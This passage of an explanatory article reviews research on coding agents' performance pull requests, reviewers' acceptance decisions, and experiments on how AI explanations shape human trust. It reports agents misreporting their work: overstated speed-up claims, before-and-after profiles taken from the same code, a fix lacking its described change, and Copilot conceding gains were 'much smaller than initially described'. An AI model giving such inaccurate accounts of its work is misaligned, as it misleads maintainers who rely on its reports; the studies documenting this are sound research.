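If the 30 fixes were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true share that deliver the claimed speed-up would run from about 42% to 75%. They weren't random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Qi and colleagues point out that their selection rules favoured small, self-contained fixes, whose gains disappear most easily, so the measured failure rate may be too high.

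The standard was also low for most of the merged fixes. Twenty came with no speed-up figure and only had to make the code 5% faster, which 14 did. Of the ten that came with a figure, four reached it, three gave a smaller speed-up, and three gave no speed-up or made the code slower.

Whether a fix was faster also depended on the workload. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes. In java-util, a Java library, an agent replaced a simple scan of a map's keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's test, but 4.8 times faster with 600 keys.

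### Faster code, different answers

The java-util change also introduced a lookup bug. If a caller inserted keys in descending order, the new code could fail to find a key that was present, presumably because a binary search needs sorted keys. The project later fixed the bug.

Qi and colleagues found such problems by generating tests for the lines each fix had changed and running them on the code before and after the fix. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 merged fixes, though in ten of these the difference was intended or harmless. The other 14 changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention, and in ten of those the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was meant to handle. One fix to a permission check let a failed condition on a child role cancel a permission that the parent role had granted. Another calculated covariance with a faster formula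 that was off by up to 13% on some data.

None of the pull requests' own tests covered these inputs, and most of those tests couldn't detect a missing speed-up either. The tests ran on the old code for 28 of the 30 fixes. They passed there for 17 fixes and failed for a performance reason for only two. Even a test with a time limit can miss the problem. In a rejected pull request to rsbuild, a build tool, the test allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in about 0.04 milliseconds.

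### Rejected claims

Only 6 of the 23 rejected fixes that ran met the standard for a reproduced claim. Qi and colleagues express both the claimed and the measured improvement as the old cost divided by the new cost, and require:

```
measured − 1 ≥ (claimed − 1) / 2
```

A fix that was said to double the speed therefore had to make the code run at least 1.5 times as fast. This is more lenient than the rule for merged fixes, which had to reach the full claimed speed-up. Only two of the 16 rejected fixes with a stated speed-up reached it in full.

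Six of the 13 fixes that failed outright made the software slower, five made no measurable difference, and one crashed. The remaining fix didn't contain the change it described, like the phantom changes that Gong and colleagues found. One fix to a Blender add-on made a benchmark 57 times slower. Its pull request included before and after profiles, but both came from the same version of the code. Another Cal.com fix ran 25% slower and returned only half the available times for one time zone.

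These measurements are rougher than those for the merged fixes. A Claude Opus agent made them, and it had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes. An invented workload might miss the conditions in which a fix helps. Seven other fixes couldn't run because they needed a live database or a very large build.

Qi and colleagues warn against comparing 18 of 30 with 6 of 23 and concluding that maintainers can recognise the fixes that work, since the two groups differ in selection, number of runs and standard. There is also little sign that maintainers measured anything. They gave no reason for 61% of rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3%.

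A reviewer can expose an overstated speed-up just by asking about it. In a project that adds graphics effects to the game Skyrim, Copilot proposed caching some data that the renderer looked up often. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice, and Copilot replied that "the performance gains are much smaller than initially described". The pull request was closed four hours after it opened.

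### A second set of measurements

In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) avoided one weakness of these tests by hiding the claim from the agent that wrote the workload. The agent saw the code and the diff, but not the pull request's title, description or commit messages. The researchers took pull requests in random order from a newer version of AIDev and analysed 82 that changed Python code. They counted a change as faster if the median time fell by at least 5% and every run of the new code was faster than every run of the old code.

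By that rule, 32 of the 82 were faster, 28 showed no clear change and 22 were slower. The output also changed in 42, though some changes were only new defaults or error messages. The 39% success rate is lower than the 60% for the merged fixes that Qi and colleagues ran, but the samples and rules differ again. An agent that doesn't know the claim may also test a different part of a large change. The sample is small and preliminary, and as many as 15 of the 82 came from one repository.

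Sehgal and colleagues also checked whether code got faster for the stated reason. If an agent says its code now reads a file once instead of repeatedly, the operating system should record fewer reads. They found at least one expected sign in 28 of the 32 faster changes. In half of those 28, though, the only sign was in the hardware counters, mostly a fall in the number of processor instructions, which almost any speed-up causes. In one photo application, Copilot claimed to have removed a slow database operation and to load images only when needed. The program ran 12% faster, but it made 3.5 times as many calls to the operating system and used 32 threads instead of 19. Timing alone would have supported Copilot's claim, even though the explanation was probably wrong.

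Of the 1,343 pull requests that Sehgal and colleagues classified, 57.3% supported their claim with reasoning alone or with nothing, and 16.5% cited a benchmark. People may not do much better, since *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that quantitative measurements were sparse in pull requests from both agents and humans.

### Many files, few performance tests

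In the study by Qi and colleagues, 46% of the fixes were architectural-level, meaning they changed several production files together for one performance mechanism. An earlier study of human fixes in 13 projects put the share at 27%, but it selected its fixes differently. The typical architectural-level fix made small edits to seven functions across four files. About a third added a cache or helper shared by several parts of the program.

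A proposal to add a shared cache can go wrong if the agent hasn't learned what the system already has. In GitButler, a program for managing Git branches, each branch on screen looked up the user's name and email separately. Copilot wrote a new service to cache them for 30 seconds and connected it to four other files. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes, explaining that "the query system has caching built in". Copilot's test confirmed that two requests for the name caused only one lookup, but it could pass whether or not the project needed a second cache.

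Agents changed tests in 37% of all the fixes, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. About a third of those used a workload too small to show whether the fix would matter in practice.

### Acceptance and the agent's record

The kind of test in a fix made no detectable difference to whether maintainers accepted it. They accepted 51% of the fixes with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those with no test change, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Reporting a measurement didn't help either. The agent's record in the repository made a much clearer difference.

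| The repository's history with the same agent | Performance fixes accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Had never received a pull request from it | 37% |
| Had received some but merged none | 31% |
| Had merged 1 to 4 | 51% |
| Had merged 5 to 19 | 58% |
| Had merged 20 or more | 70% |

Acceptance also varied with how often a repository had merged agent pull requests before. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

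Maintainers may still have taken the code into account. Merged fixes deleted more of the lines they touched (26% against 15%), so they tended to replace code instead of adding to it. Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pairing a merged fix with a rejected one from the same agent and repository. Without being told the outcomes, the model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because the rejected one added more machinery. Its training data may have influenced some of these choices by including the outcomes, but the result suggests that the fixes differed in ways that the researchers' categories didn't capture.

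Maintainers have little time, so it makes some sense for them to rely on an agent's record. Twenty merged pull requests suggest that an agent can build the project and follow its conventions, but they don't show that its speed-ups worked, because a merge doesn't require a measurement. A speed-up that does nothing is unlikely to bring complaints, since the software runs as it did before, so it counts as a success and may make the next claim easier to accept. The record may also come mostly from other kinds of work, such as documentation, and the model behind an agent's name can change.

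Some of these records also reflect one person's habits, because the person running Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually merged its work too, often within an hour and without comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save some audio data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. It compared a new field with the current audio but never set that field, so the program kept recomputing the data every time.

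An agent's record can reasonably guide how closely a maintainer reads its code, but it gives little reason to believe a particular speed-up figure. Checking the figure needn't take much time or money. Qi and colleagues allowed at most 30 minutes for each rejected fix. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, an agent wrote a usable workload for 61% of the pull requests it tried, at about $0.37 each. Neither study tested whether agents with longer records make more accurate claims, and the link between record and acceptance is only a correlation.

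### Later tasks

A merged change also becomes the starting point for later work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested how such changes affect that work. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own.

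One sequence shows how a change can pass its tests and still cause trouble. A project called parse_crontab needed to work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement for the whole file:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range
```

Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, edited only the places that the task's tests used. Its version and the developer's both passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code in the project relied on the developer's definition of `xrange`, which the agent's version lacked, so 8 of the 10 tests in the third task failed on the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the later code to fit their own solution. Still, an agent that had looked at the whole file might have seen that the problem extended beyond the tested lines.

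This case isn't typical. Across 1,996 later tasks, with five coding systems and two models, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, their success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. But in two-thirds of these tasks, the agent's own starting code already failed an earlier test. The agents couldn't see the tests and almost never repaired the failures.

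When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents completed that task 57.0% of the time starting from their own code and 54.3% starting from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage of building on agents' code comes mainly from faults the agents leave behind, not from the code being harder to work with. Their evidence that the code is not much harder to work with comes from the third of tasks where the agents' earlier work had gone well, and those tasks were probably easier than the rest.

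Patel, Hou and colleagues (June 2026) reached a different result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They had agents rewrite missing functions, kept only the versions that passed the existing tests, and then gave agents the same follow-up task on the human and the agent code. Agents did worse on the agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. They did better in three and equally well in one.

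The two studies used different models. Patel and colleagues found the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks often span several files, while most of the changes in the other study touched only one. Patel and colleagues also used well-known benchmarks, so the models may have remembered the human code from training. Common measures of code complexity mostly didn't explain the failures. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors, like the change from `None` to an error in the shop example.

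## How explanations change the way people check code

Maintainers merged many of the agents' changes meant to speed up code, with little sign that anyone had measured their effect. Convincing explanations may be one reason people skip such checks, though they could also make checking easier by showing the reader where to look. LLM judges may favour fluent answers, but only experiments on people can show how fluent text affects human reviewers.

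### A code review experiment with 34 participants

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people to accept or reject nine code changes, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the participants did the tasks in May 2025, so the model is old. The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit people who knew some Python. Sixteen described themselves as software engineers or developers, and most of the others were students or had other jobs.

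Each participant reviewed three changes under each of three conditions, in random order. One condition showed only GPT-4o's recommendation. Another added a list of five to ten comments on things like naming, error handling and efficiency, about 320 words in all. The third also highlighted the code each comment referred to, and hovering over a highlight opened a longer explanation, which added about 470 words per change. After each set of three changes, participants rated seven statements about the AI, such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time," on a five-point scale.

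| What participants saw | Average trust (out of 5) | Followed the recommendation | Average time per change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (66.7%) | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89.2%) | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77.5%) | 166 seconds |

Average trust rose with each added layer of explanation, but participants followed GPT-4o's recommendation most often when they had only the comments. They went against it 34 times with no explanation, 11 times with only the comments, and 23 times with the detailed explanations.

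Gao and colleagues conclude that trust in the AI didn't correlate with following its recommendation. They base this on the averages for the three conditions, and don't report whether participants who trusted the AI more also followed it more. Average trust and average agreement were both lowest when participants had no explanation, so the two weren't completely unrelated.

A sample of 34 participants is enough to detect large differences. The published test statistics imply that participants followed the recommendation about 12 to 33 points more often with comments than with no explanation, and that detailed explanations raised trust by 0.3 to 0.8 points compared with none. The more surprising result, that extra detail made people follow the AI less, is much less certain. The difference was 12 points, with a plausible range of about 0 to 24 after correcting for three comparisons. The differences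 in time could also easily be due to chance.

Those ranges allow for variation between people but not between code changes, and there were only nine changes. An error in the shuffling also paired some sets of changes with some conditions more often than others, so part of the difference between conditions may come from the code. All nine changes were short, self-contained edits to a public collection of textbook algorithms, so nobody had to look for callers in other files.

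Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations prompt scrutiny because they give readers more to disagree with. The participants' written reasons slightly support this. Only people who had seen the detailed explanations wrote that they disagreed with the AI's reasoning or were unsure about it. One of them found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation to reject the change, and accepted the change instead.

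By the study's standard, that participant was wrong. All nine of GPT-4o's recommendations matched the project's actual decisions, so someone who followed them blindly would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations lead people to accept bad advice, or whether the extra scrutiny would have helped them catch it. A project's decision also doesn't prove that the code was good or bad.

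Many participants probably skimmed. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the comments and detailed explanations together would take more than three minutes to read. Participants in that condition spent an average of 2 minutes 46 seconds on the whole task, including looking at the code and writing a reason for their decision. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from explanations that people hadn't fully read. Participants may still have been more careful than usual, because the researchers required the written reason after some people in a pilot study rushed.

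In the experiment, GPT-4o explained its verdicts on code it hadn't written, and it recommended rejecting five of the nine changes. A coding agent that explains its own design nearly always argues for accepting it, and its explanation may describe files that the reviewer has never opened. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would read such an explanation more sceptically, because the agent is defending its own work, or less sceptically, because they have no second opinion to compare it with.

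### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

An earlier and much larger study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), did include wrong advice. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with about 100 completing each version of a task. Two tasks were to decide whether a beer review or a book review was positive. The third used logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

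Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84% alone. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

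The logic questions come close to testing the effect of fluency. One of the researchers shortened the book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences, then wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at a similar length. The explanations for right and wrong answers therefore read much alike. A coding agent can likewise write equally clear rationales for a sound design and a faulty one.

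The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did 5% better if they saw an explanation of its answer than if they saw its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after every item whether they had been right, whereas a reviewer who approves a faulty design may not learn of the mistake for months.

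When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers also tried showing people the case for its second choice alongside the case for its first. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting an answer didn't necessarily help them find the right one. Similarly, when a reviewer doubts a design, somebody still has to read the code.

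### Mazes with the path drawn in

Other experiments found that explanations can reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people won't bother. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants in all.

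Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Checking a highlighted path takes much less work than solving a large maze, but about as much as solving a small one.

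The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the same path as a long series of written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and an exploratory comparison found no difference between written directions and no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

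These results are encouraging, but a maze is unusually easy to check. Every wrong answer came with a visible error, such as a path through a wall, that people could recognise without specialist knowledge. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI explanations aren't this good. Errors in an explanation of a codebase are harder to see, because often the only sign of one is in a file that the explanation doesn't mention.

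The two sets of results are consistent if explanations help only when people can use them to check the answer, as Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability*. For example, a highlighted phrase in a beer review shows what influenced the AI, but the rest of the review may contradict it. By contrast, people can follow a highlighted path through a maze to check whether the exit is right. Similarly, some mathematical problems take a very long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a proposed solution.

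Fok and Weld compiled 29 earlier results and recorded whether people working with an AI did better than either did alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the answer. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough without an explanation. Fok and Weld classified explanations from studies whose results were already known, so their table illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

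They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI actually reached its answer. This matters for code review because nobody can easily confirm an agent's account of its own reasoning. A list of callers can help a reviewer even if the agent compiled it after making the edit.

### Two ways to say that callers handle null

Suppose an agent changes a Java function called `findDiscount` so that it returns `null` for an unknown discount code instead of raising an error. The agent could justify the change in one sentence: "This change is safe because all callers handle null." The sentence is clear and relevant, and it may well be true, but to check it the reviewer has to find every caller and work out what each one does with `null`.

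The agent could instead make the same claim like this:

```text
All three callers handle null:
  checkout/Cart.java:88         shows "no discount"
  email/Receipt.java:41         leaves out the discount line
  admin/SalesReport.java:130    counts the discount as zero

List the callers:  git grep -nw findDiscount
Test the callers:  mvn test -Dtest=CartTest,ReceiptTest,SalesReportTest
```

Both versions are fluent, but only the second makes the claim easier to check. The reviewer can open three lines of code, run the search to see whether the list is complete, and run the tests, and any of these steps could prove the agent wrong.

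The search command matters most, because the claim is about all callers and the list includes only those the agent found. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit in mazes. If the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect that drawing the path to one exit won't help much, because the reader has to compare it with the other two. With the search command, the reviewer can judge whether the search was broad enough and look for callers missing from the list. In the shop example, a reviewer who saw the search pattern might have noticed the gap.

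Even the second version doesn't prove that the change is safe. A text search can miss a call that the program assembles while it runs. One of the callers might pass the `null` on to another function, whose callers would then need checking. The tests may never use an unknown discount code, so they could pass even if a caller handles `null` badly. The reviewer also has to know enough Java to recognise such a caller.

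The added detail could do harm if nobody uses it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that some caller can't handle `null`, and that such a bug would take four hours of work. A check that would catch the bug is then worth up to 12 minutes (5% of 240 minutes). Finding and reading the callers from scratch might take half an hour, so the reviewer skips it. With the list and commands, it might take five minutes, so the reviewer does it. But if the tidy list leads the reviewer to lower the estimate to 1%, the check is worth only 2.4 minutes, and the reviewer skips it again.

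An explanation can make checking easier while also making it seem less necessary. The maze experiments mainly show the first effect, and the logic questions show the second. Gao and colleagues found that people trusted the most detailed explanations most, which is a reason to expect the second effect in code review too.

Researchers would have to vary the explanation and the correctness of the code separately to find out which effect is larger. Gao and colleagues propose a step in this direction, with six conditions that combine three levels of explanation with correct or flawed recommendations. For design proposals, researchers could also compare two equally fluent explanations of the same length, only one of which includes evidence that the reader can check, and pair each with both sound and faulty code. They could record whether people opened the callers and ran the commands, as well as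 whether they approved the change.

### How researchers check AI-written code

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how to check AI-written code. In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked scientists who program to describe one recent task they had done with an AI tool and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. They analyzed the responses in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Of the 527 written accounts, 506 were clear enough to classify. Nearly all the respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and students were the largest group.

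| Check | Share of the 506 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
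| Used unit tests or another test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

About 44% of the accounts mentioned more than one check. People combined checks less often when they were fixing bugs. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check. Running the code is often sufficient to show that an error message has gone, but it may not reveal that the fix changed something else.

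The percentages are probably too low, since people don't mention everything they do. The researchers also counted phrases like "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite. Even so, tests were rarer in these accounts than in the respondents' usual programming, where 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests.

Some respondents described the trade-off that Vasconcelos and colleagues propose. One wrote about a growing piece of code, "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". Others chose checks that took little effort. One made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the AI's code on them. This takes a few minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how well the AI explains its code.

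The respondents also rated how confident they were that they could evaluate the AI's output. This confidence had no clear relationship with the kind or number of checks they reported (r = 0.05 for number). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (r = 0.30). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust may partly replace checking, but also that respondents' accounts may have been too brief to show a real link between checks and confidence. Either way, a reviewer saying that a change looks fine is weak evidence that they checked it thoroughly.

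The survey's findings may apply less well to users of coding agents, since about 62% of the respondents mainly used ChatGPT and only seven people named Claude Code. Users of a chat tool are often the first to run the code, whereas a coding agent has often run it already. In that case, the user learns less by running it again on the same input than by comparing the result with a known answer.
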